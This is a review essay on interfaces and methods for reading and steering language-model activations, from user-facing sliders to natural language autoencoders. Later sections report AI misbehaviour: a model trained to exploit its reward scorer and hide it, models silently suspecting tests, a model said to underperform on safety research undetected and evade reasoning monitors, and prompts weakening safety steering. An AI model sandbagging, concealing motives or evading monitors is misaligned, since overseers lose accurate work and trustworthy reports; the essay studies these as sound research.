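Nineteen people asked the chatbot for a party outfit, a trip itinerary and an exercise plan. They used the plain chatbot for one task, the dashboard without controls for another, and the dashboard with controls for the third. All had used chatbots before, 16 were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates.

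After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One woman said she felt a little offended at not being understood. A man who hadn't mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classed him as female. Although the model was wrong about his gender, the dashboard served its purpose by showing why he was getting those suggestions.

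Nearly half the participants found biased behaviour, many of them by changing settings and comparing answers. When one participant planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days, which Chen and colleagues hadn't expected. Another got much shorter answers after changing the education or socioeconomic setting. Three people got more detailed answers when gender was set to male, and a woman wanted to know why the chatbot hadn't suggested hiking to her.

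These discoveries are tentative because each rests on a few answers, and pinning may push the activations further than an ordinary conversation would. For example, someone who only mentions a tight budget might still get ten days in the Maldives. To check, researchers would have to compare the pinned answers with answers to users whose messages imply the same thing, and generate each answer several times.

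Participants could also have run these experiments by typing "I'm on a low income". Five of them brought up the comparison themselves and preferred clicking to typing out their details. But they couldn't have typed a correction to an assumption they didn't know the model had made, and this is the strongest argument that TalkTuner offers something a prompt doesn't. The study didn't test asking the chatbot to guess the user's age, though. The answer might have been much the same, because the reading probes read the model's internal state just as it is about to state such a guess. Chen and colleagues point out that language models are unreliable at explaining how they arrived at an answer, but guessing someone's age is a simpler request.

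Trust rose in some cases and fell in others. Ten participants linked their trust to how accurately the chatbot had modeled them, and the controls helped when the model was wrong. Finding stereotypes lowered trust. One woman got better answers when she set her gender to male, and said it made her sad that the best settings didn't match her own profile. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the inferences, and seven worried about privacy, including the use of their details for advertising. Some of them still said they would rather see the inferences than have them hidden. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the user model at 6.11 and their wish to use the controls at 6.00.

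### A display that people liked and didn't use

Nobody tested whether TalkTuner's users could predict the chatbot better with the dashboard than without it. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) came closer, in a randomized study with 80 people. Each participant wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions for a chatbot, to create a companion that gives emotional support. Llama 3.2 3B read the prompt, and a program scored the prompt on eight traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. Each score measured how far the activation at the prompt's last token pointed along that trait's mean-difference direction. The researchers built each direction from replies that showed the trait and replies that showed its opposite. Forty-two participants saw the scores as a circular chart before they chatted for ten minutes, and the other 38 chatted without it.

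Before seeing the chart, participants predicted their companion's traits, and their predictions differed from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy. Even so, seeing the chart had no measurable effect on how they worked. Participants who saw it wrote 1.64 versions of their prompt on average, against 1.58 in the other group. The two groups ended up with similar companions, and those who saw it felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting it again.

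They also trusted their companions more after the chat (5.60 against 5.13), though they were not measurably better at foreseeing problems. The added trust would be a bad result if it held up, but it may not. It was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach statistical significance (p = 0.042), and trust didn't rise more in one group than in the other over the session.

The chart also may not have measured some traits reliably. When Karny and colleagues tested it on prompts that asked for a given amount of each trait, the requested amount explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits including empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. The chart did give one participant a useful warning. The participant noticed that it gave honesty a low priority although the prompt had asked for honesty, and the companion then presented false information.

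*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports a better result. Its participants came for two sessions and were told to watch how the AI's personality changed and to form a mental model of its behaviour. This may explain much of the difference. People who are watching for changes have a use for a display of the model's activations, whereas most of Karny and colleagues' participants were already happy with the companion they had made.

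### Steerable Chatbots: a slider for budget or luxury

TalkTuner's controls change what the model assumes about a person. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) built controls for what the person wants. They focused on everyday requests, such as gift ideas and restaurant tips, made at the start of a conversation, when the chatbot knows nothing about the user.

To build the controls, GPT-4o wrote answers for people at either end of a preference, such as budget and luxury. The researchers trained a probe in each layer to separate the two kinds of answer, and used its weights as the steering direction in Gemma 2 9B. They limited the strength to a range in which the text stayed fluent, and relabelled that range from −100 to 100. Participants tried four versions of the chatbot:

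- In the first, they could only type.
- The second added a slider that they could move at any time.
- The third began with a calibration, in which people compared two answers written at different strengths. If the strengths were −50 and 50 and someone slightly preferred the second answer, the program moved the first strength to 0 and asked again.
- The fourth had no manual control. The program changed the strength after each message, so "too expensive" moved it towards budget.

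Fourteen people used all four versions, each for a different task, after rating their own preferences from 1 to 10. To measure how far an answer leaned towards luxury, Bo and colleagues compared it with Yelp reviews of expensive and cheap places:

effect = cos(answer, luxury reviews) − cos(answer, budget reviews)

A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and cos measures how similar two lists are. For each version, the table gives the answers' correlation with the steering strength and with people's stated preferences.

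| Version | Strength and answers | Stated preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Typing only | none | 0.11 |
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learned setting | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The slider gave people answers much closer to their stated preferences than typing did, and calibration gave the closest answers. Yet under calibration, the steering strength had almost no relation to what the chatbot wrote. One participant's calibration ended at −75, well towards budget, but they wanted something grander and kept typing requests for reputable or designer options until the answers changed. So typing must have accounted for much of the close match under calibration.

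The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. The analysis treats each reply as a separate data point, but each of the 14 people contributed several replies on the same task with the same preference. With one data point per person, a correlation of 0.46 wouldn't be statistically significant.

Participants didn't report being more satisfied with the steered versions than with typing alone, feeling more in control or being more likely to use them, but they expected the steered versions to remember their preferences better. Of the three steered versions, six people rated the slider as the one they were most likely to use, five the learned setting and three the calibration. Bo and colleagues then found that people were significantly more satisfied with their favourite than with typing alone. But the highest of three ratings will usually be higher than a single rating, even if the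 versions are equally good.

They argue that steering sets a background against which the model interprets a request. If someone with little money types "I want to treat myself!", an ordinary chatbot may suggest a restaurant with a Michelin star. A model already steered towards budget should instead suggest something at the upper end of what that person can afford. The goal is sensible, though a standing instruction that the user has little money might also achieve it.

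No version tested that. The plain chatbot didn't ask about preferences or suggest anything to specify, and Bo and colleagues call it a relatively weak baseline. A slider from "budget" to "luxury" prompts users to consider how much they want to spend. If the plain chatbot had started by asking about this, the gap might have been much smaller.

### Do readers notice the slider's effect?

A slider is useful only if people can perceive what it does to the text. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 190 readers, who gave more than 7,000 ratings. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for each of six emotions from 53,994 labeled Reddit comments, then added it at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Each reader rated 48 texts from 0 to 7 for each emotion and for comprehensibility.

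| Target emotion | Rated intensity, unsteered | Rated intensity at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People clearly noticed five of the six emotions. Joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell, much as traits did when Bas and Novak turned up their vectors. The text became harder to understand as the strength rose. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which made the emotions stronger while keeping the text easy to follow. They left out strengths above 0.35 because the text had often become incoherent in their trials.

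Steering towards anger raised an automatic classifier's score for disgust from 0.2 to just over 0.5, while the score for anger only reached about 0.2. Someone using a slider labelled "anger" wouldn't know from the label that it had this off-target effect.

The readers compared steered texts only with each other, not with texts produced by prompting the model to "sound more fearful". *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) did include prompting among the methods it compared, with five raters each judging 200 pairs of texts. Their preferences broadly agreed with GPT-4o's but were less lopsided, so scores from automatic judges may exaggerate the differences between methods. This is a weak check because there were only five raters, all of them authors of the paper.

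Internal sliders are probably most promising for emotion and personality. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering a small Llama model scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting it. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A model can write more warmly by using what is already in its activations, but a steering direction doesn't give it the facts of someone's life.

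In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots steered towards or away from seeking a relationship with the user. Over 20 daily sessions, people's preferences for the chatbots varied with the steering strength. The researchers set the strength, as a company could, so the result is weak evidence of what people would choose for themselves.

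### DimSteer: sliders made from the model's own drafts

TalkTuner and Steerable Chatbots offer controls that their designers chose in advance. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that looks for controls to suit the text at hand. The tool relies on *recognition over recall*, the interface design principle that people find it easier to pick a useful option when they see it, as in a menu, than to think of it unaided, as with an empty prompt box.

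For each request, DimSteer generates 30 drafts with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. For each draft, it averages the layer 21 activations over all the tokens. It then uses principal component analysis, as GANSpace did with image generators, to find the directions along which the drafts differ most.

Suppose four drafts have activations (5, 3), (1, 1), (2.5, 3) and (3.5, 1). Their average is (3, 2), and subtracting it gives (2, 1), (−2, −1), (−0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). The first two drafts lie at opposite ends of one line, and the last two lie at opposite ends of another line at right angles to it. The squared distances from the average add up to 10 along the first line and 2.5 along the second. The first component is therefore the direction (2, 1), scaled to length 1, and it accounts for 80% of the variation.

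DimSteer keeps up to three components. A second model, Llama 3 8B, gives each one a short label, such as "Formality", based on drafts from both ends. The interface shows the label, a sample of text from each end, and how prominent the component was. If two labels are similar, DimSteer drops the weaker component. Users can also type in a quality of their own, and DimSteer builds a mean-difference direction for it.

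Moving the sliders changes the activation at layer 21 for each new token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃)

Each v is a direction of length 1, and each a is a slider position between −1.5 and 1.5. Multiplying by ‖h‖, the activation's length, makes the positions comparable across tokens. A single slider at either end therefore adds a vector 1.5 times as long as the activation. In the Eiffel Tower experiment on a different model, the best setting was about half the activation's length. Mallavarapu and Gu used a pilot to pick a layer where the changes were visible and the text stayed fluent, but no independent readers rated the drafts from the study.

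#### Sixteen writers, with and without sliders

Sixteen people revised five drafts with typed instructions and the same five with DimSteer. Half started with DimSteer. Four of the tasks, such as describing a night market or writing an urgent message about a crashed service, were the same for everyone, and the fifth was the participant's own. Before each task, people wrote down what they wanted to change. The researchers told them to rely on DimSteer's sliders and not to type instructions when using it, although the program allows both.

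| | Typed instructions | DimSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Effort (median, 1–7) | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration (median, 1–7) | 5 | 2 |
| Success (median, 1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |
| Revisions per task (median) | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The sliders saved participants a lot of effort. Every participant found them less demanding and less frustrating than typing and finished faster with them, although a new draft took about 15 seconds to appear after each move. Participants also made more changes with the sliders, so they saved time by making each change faster. Their times varied surprisingly little for people who were free to revise until they were satisfied, from 5.3 to 6.2 minutes with typing and from 3.0 to 3.5 minutes with sliders.

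The rule against typing could explain much of this. Dragging a slider takes less thought than writing a sentence, and someone with three sliders runs out of things to try sooner than someone with a blank box. The answers to Mallavarapu and Gu's other questions fit this explanation. Nine people felt more in control with the sliders and seven with typing, and they split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. Those who preferred typing valued being able to say exactly what they wanted, and several participants asked for both.

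The participants agreed that the sliders offered things they wanted to adjust. Fifteen of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt, and the other was neutral. This is the main evidence for recognition over recall, but it should be discounted somewhat because they answered after using the sliders, and many of the labels, such as "Formality", "Enthusiasm" and "Directness", are ordinary requests. Two participants had already put their wishes into words that a chatbot would understand. One had written beforehand that a message needed "more seriousness" and then recognized "Formality" as what they meant. Another wanted a message more "straight to the point" and found "Directness".

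A better example came from someone who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable, couldn't think how to describe it, and liked the slider labelled "Dissonance". For a fairer count, independent judges could compare the notes people wrote before each task with the slider labels and decide how often a slider offered something new.

An earlier test of the same method also complicates the claim. Eight people wrote 245 requests for changes to texts from 20 prompts. About 73% of the method's top two directions matched a request, so people can think of most of these controls, though any one person might miss them. The directions covered only about 44% of the requested changes, which explains why five of the 16 writers added their own sliders.

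Participants also worried about side effects. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, they gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 7, which isn't reliably above neutral. Thirteen people checked the results with a view that marked the differences between drafts, and nine kept it open throughout.

### The slider or the internals?

People might like these tools because they work on activations or because they have sliders. A slider can also work by changing the prompt. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such designs, including Textoshop, an editor that inserts a 0-to-10 rating into the prompt. The paper's own system, Malleable Prompting, lets users turn any phrase in a prompt into a control. "Funny" becomes a slider, "3 paragraphs" a counter, and "add a table" a switch.

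The program changes the next-token distribution and leaves the activations alone. For a slider, it runs the model on the prompt with and without the phrase and compares the probabilities:

log p′ = log p(without) + λ · (log p(with) − log p(without))

Suppose "hilarious" has a probability of 0.01 without the word "funny" in the prompt and 0.03 with it. At λ = 1, the probability is 0.03, the same as with an ordinary prompt. At λ = 2, the program applies the ratio of 3 twice, which gives 0.09 before it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The slider runs from 0 to 3. The calculation is the same as in DExperts, but it uses a phrase instead of two fine-tuned models, so it needs no training examples.

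Zhang and colleagues compared this with writing the setting into the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7", on Qwen3-8B. A language model rated how strongly each text showed the quality. If a control works perfectly, moving it up one step raises the rating by one. Their method raised it by 0.61 on average, and the number in the prompt raised it by 0.32. Adjusting probabilities therefore worked better than changing the prompt, at least on this small model, though the language model's ratings agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

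Twelve people then used both Malleable Prompting and an ordinary chat window on the same model to reproduce given texts as closely as they could, so success didn't depend on their own opinion of the result. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of four criteria with the controls and 3.31 with chat alone, a difference of about one criterion for every three texts. The task probably favored the controls, because the researchers had defined the target texts by the same kinds of setting that the controls offer, such as audience, tone and format.

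Participants also rated their sense of control at 6.25 out of 7 with the controls and 4.08 without them, and transparency at 6.17 and 3.08. One participant liked the controls because a request in the chat window to cut a text by about half had made it far too short, and the only way to lengthen it was to add more adverbs to the request. For simple tasks, though, eight of the 12 participants preferred typing.

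So people can get finer adjustment and a stronger feeling of control from a tool that doesn't change the activations. As with Cococo, the ratings cover several features together. Besides its sliders, Malleable Prompting suggests preferences, keeps a map of earlier versions, and highlights the words that each slider made more or less likely. In 81% of cases, the highlights correctly indicated whether moving the slider would make a word more or less likely, compared with 67% for words without a highlight. The study didn't test whether the highlights helped people predict the changes.

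Mallavarapu and Gu also claim that the model's activations are a good source of ideas for DimSteer's sliders. They tested this with eight more people, who saw only the labels and compared DimSteer's sets of three with sets that GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial chatbot, had suggested for the same writing tasks. People preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons. They judged individual labels useful about equally often (81% for DimSteer, 84% for the chatbot), but found DimSteer's both useful and unexpected more often (29% against 17%). The activations may therefore add some unexpected ideas. Nobody moved a slider in this test, so it doesn't show whether the unexpected controls worked as well as the obvious ones.

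None of these studies compared different control methods behind the same panel of sliders. A study that did could have one group's sliders change activations, another's change next-token probabilities, and a third's change only a number in the prompt. It would also need a fourth group whose sliders did nothing except generate a new draft, like a temperature setting the model ignores. Participants would need more than one session. TalkTuner, Steerable Chatbots, DimSteer and Malleable Prompting all had people try an unfamiliar tool once, and people can be enthusiastic about a new display that makes no difference to what they do, as they were about Karny and colleagues' chart.

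## Words or internal controls for capable models: natural language autoencoders

Each slider in those studies had a label of one or two words. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes an activation in several sentences of English and can turn an edited description back into an activation. This lets a person read a model's internal state, and sometimes change it, through ordinary text. The method is also relevant to a wider dispute about whether internal controls are still useful now that models follow written instructions so well.

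### Turning an activation into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the *verbalizer*, takes a single activation in place of an input word and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original activation. The activations come from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

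Training tries to make the round trip end where it started:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and the error is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The verbalizer writes several candidate texts for each activation. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, favours the texts from which the reconstructor rebuilds the activation best. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better use of the texts. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

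FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.5 and the round trip gave 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require readable English. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and they penalized the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

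### From rabbit to mouse

One test uses a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break mentions a rabbit several times, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme before it starts the second line.

To find out whether that plan matters, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference for steering at the line break:

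Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

h′ = h + a · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Suppose activations held two numbers, and the reconstructor turned the original text into (0.6, 0.3) and the edited text into (0.2, 0.6). The difference would be (−0.4, 0.3), which has a length of 0.5, so scaling it to length 1 gives (−0.8, 0.6). If the real activation had a length of 10 and the strength a was 0.5, steering would add (−4, 3) to it. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels most of what the two texts have in common. The real activation keeps whatever the explanation left out, much as Templeton and colleagues kept the error term when they clamped the bridge feature.

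At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

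A user who wants a mouse in the poem can ask for one, and a model as capable as Opus 4.6 will almost always include it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the edit to test whether the explanation described something that affects what the model writes, not to beat other ways of steering. The edit is fairly good evidence that it does.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", though, so the vector might simply promote words about mice. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token at the end of the formula and steered with the difference, averaged over five explanations. The edit changed only how the text described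 the reward, but the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The state then influences the choice, but it could be a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers rather than a belief. The weaker reading seems safer, especially as the behaviour changed with small changes to the prompt and didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

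### An edited explanation against a one-line prompt

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) compared steering by edited explanation with a prompt. Both targeted reasoning models' habit of often stopping to recheck the working they write out before they answer. Vitenko trained a small autoencoder on Qwen3-1.7B and used it to explain 35 points in one solution where the model was about to doubt itself. The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what comes next. Vitenko replaced that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, averaged the resulting differences into one direction, and added that direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens.

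Single small edits changed the model's behavior roughly as their text implied. The "continue" edit cut the rate of self-doubt from 96.5% to 74.2% at points where the model nearly always doubted itself, while a random vector cut it only to 94.1%. An edit predicting doubt raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1% at points where the model rarely doubted itself.

In the comparison, the prompt was to solve concisely and avoid repeating calculations. The table shows how many tokens each method saved and by how many percentage points accuracy changed.

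| Questions | Steering: tokens saved | Steering: accuracy | Prompt: tokens saved | Prompt: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, all 1,319 | 45.8% | −0.82 | 34.9% | −0.09 |
| The 322 of these that were harder for the model | 51.0% | −0.16 | 32.1% | +2.64 |
| Harder mathematics, 500 questions | 31.3% | −3.05 | 23.9% | −1.75 |

Steering always saved more tokens than the prompt but was always less accurate. On competition problems, it saved only 14% of tokens and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Some of the model's second thoughts catch real mistakes, and a fixed direction suppresses useful and useless ones alike. A model prompted to "avoid repeating calculations" may be better able to keep the checks it needs. With adjusted strengths, the direction also shortened the reasoning of larger Qwen models by 30% to 35% on ordinary mathematics questions, but every size lost accuracy on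 the competition problems. Vitenko didn't test whether hand-written sentences would give as good a direction without the verbalizer, so it isn't clear how much the explanations contributed.

### Explanations that invent details

The explanation of the carrot couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims in explanations against the source text, and a substantial share were false. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records, for example, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and confirm anything important by another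 method.

A false statement about what the model is thinking is much harder to catch than a false quotation, which a reader can check against the text. Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective can't rule out such statements. Good reconstruction shows that a text is enough to identify an activation, but a shelf mark also identifies a library book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an earlier result that fits this argument. Explanations from a related system identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

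Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the explanations on questions with known answers. Qwen3-8B judged a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, more accurately when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The explanations therefore brought out knowledge that the model had but couldn't easily report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, which leaves explanations less to add. This suggests that the more capable a model is, the more people can learn by asking it, provided it answers honestly.

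With longer training, scores for revealing the techniques behind a mathematics answer rose and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. A short final phase that rewarded true claims made the explanations substantially more accurate, but applying that reward throughout training made them vague.

### Finding what a model doesn't say

The strongest argument for reading activations is that they can reveal what a model leaves out of its replies. In safety tests, Claude sometimes writes that the scenario looks artificial. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test far more often than it said so. Explanations of the model's activations showed such signs on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

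These percentages depend heavily on the method. The researchers explained 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if a grader found a sign of suspicion in even one explanation. With that rule, a false alarm on one explanation in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. Some of the explanations also named the benchmark. SWE-bench problems are public and have a distinctive format, so the model may have recognized them without suspecting that anyone was testing its behaviour.

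The comparisons between conditions are more convincing than the percentages. The measure fell or stayed level when researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea that it was in a test, and fell when they steered it away. They didn't compare the measure with asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that asking might work too, but a question could lead the model to conclusions it hadn't reached while replying, and the answer is only useful if it is honest.

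An auditing game tested whether the explanations help someone find a hidden motive. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed tastes of the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it worked out that the model knew about these tastes and was exploiting them. With natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoders, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

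The improvement is large, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six games. The result also depended on the layer. The autoencoder used in the game read activations from just before the model's midpoint. Explanations from another autoencoder, trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, never mentioned the scoring system. When the auditor could search the documents from the first stage of training, it did well by searching alone, and the explanations added nothing.

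Compute also limits these audits. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million generated tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of explanations by averaging the activations over a stretch of text. This helped them find fabricated records, which affect many tokens in a row, but it diluted the signal from secrets that appear at only one or two tokens.

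### The case for words and the case for internal controls

Words are expressive and combine freely. A user can ask in one sentence for a formal letter that is warm in its last paragraph and never mentions the price, and no slider expresses "in its last paragraph" or "never". Vitenko's prompt had this advantage over a direction that applied equally at every paragraph break. Words also seem to work better on stronger models, since prompting's lead in AxBench was larger on the larger model.

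AI labs now use prose to describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2026 version of the Spec organizes its guidance around five values, including honesty and care, and drops much of the earlier detail about style. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps fixed rules for some high-stakes cases. These documents are evidence that prose is the best way to state a complicated intention, but they are weaker evidence for prompting, because Anthropic uses its constitution in training, which changes the weights.

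Internal controls have three advantages over prompts in principle. Their strength can be adjusted by degrees, though a number in a prompt allows some of this too. They can reach states that the model doesn't put into words, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. And they don't depend on the model's willingness to comply, because the program running the model changes the activations directly.

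A case OpenAI reported in November 2026 shows why the third advantage could matter. GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research and didn't tell anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. The shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Asking such a model to try harder relies on cooperation it isn't giving. OpenAI also found that the model could evade monitors that read its written reasoning when researchers told it to. But steering away the doubts might also remove good judgement, since OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

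### Can a model resist steering?

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model can sometimes return to the question even while it is being steered off topic. They asked five models to explain everyday topics while turning up a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and turned up a feature for body positions, it first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down. With the steering still active, it then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability correctly, apart from a stray reference to a law of optics.

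This behavior, called Endogenous Steering Resistance, is rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. None of the five models restarted in 7,892 unsteered replies. The measure counts only explicit restarts, so it misses replies in which a model drifts back to the subject without comment.

Rereading its own text can explain much of the model's recovery, though the model may also detect the interference inside itself. The researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic reply and let it continue. The copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

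Rereading explains less of what happens afterwards. The researchers scored how well the steered model kept to the subject after three different beginnings:

| Beginning of the reply | Score for the rest (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| An on-topic passage of matching length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

An ordinary on-topic passage accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may be a stronger cue, or from something inside the model. Setting 26 features associated with self-correction to zero reduced successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of replies, so those features contribute to recovery.

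Researchers can also train models to notice steering, but *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found that noticing it didn't help the models resist.

So far, the claim that internal controls work without the model's cooperation mostly holds. Llama 3.3 70B carried on without an explicit restart in more than nine replies out of ten. Vitenko's direction was still suppressing doubt in the fiftieth paragraph of an answer, and doubt is how Llama recovers. But written instructions can weaken steering. Adding a sentence telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. A user's prompt might therefore undo some of the steering a company applies for safety. The evidence comes from models well behind the best of late 2026, which nobody outside the laboratories can test in the same way.

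### Do prompts and steering change the same thing?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) argue in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that words and internal controls both work by changing how strongly a model believes that a concept applies, such as "I am playing a narcissist".

They asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 examples answered in the chosen persona, and the researchers also steered the model with a mean-difference vector for that persona. Their formula for the model's belief is

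log odds = b + a·m + g·Nᵏ

The odds are the probability that the persona applies divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here b is the model's starting belief, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants a and g set how much steering and examples count. Because k is less than 1, each new example adds a little less than the one before. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior belief and examples add evidence.

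The table gives the probability that the model answers in the persona, using the invented values b = −6, a = 2, g = 1 and k = 0.5.

| Steering strength | No examples | 16 examples | 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 88% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 98% |

Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach a 50% probability. At a steering strength of 1 it needs 16, and at a strength of 2 only 4. Steering and examples can therefore substitute for each other, and their effects add up. The probability changes slowly at first and then fast, so a small step on a slider may do nothing in a short conversation and change the model's character in a long one. Bigelow and colleagues' fitted formula predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths not used in the fitting, with a correlation of 0.98.

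If this is right, steering works more by influencing how the model interprets its situation than by bypassing that interpretation. That would fit Šekrst and Geld's suggestion that the edited explanation about rewards acted like a changed prompt. It would also help explain why a user's words can partly undo steering.

Nearly all the evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about personas, and the prompts contained examples rather than the kind of instructions people usually type. The formula describes average behaviour and fails at high steering strengths, which damage the text. Steering worked only in one or a few layers, and in some other models it had no clear effect. Even where the formula holds, the two methods differ in practice, because a user can write and read a prompt, but only someone running the model can add a vector to its activations.

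### Who can read or change a model's activations

No leading commercial model appears to let its users inspect or adjust its internals. Golden Gate Claude came closest, but only Anthropic controlled its steering. Providers are unlikely to offer this access soon, because activations would reveal far more about a model than the log-probabilities they have already withdrawn.

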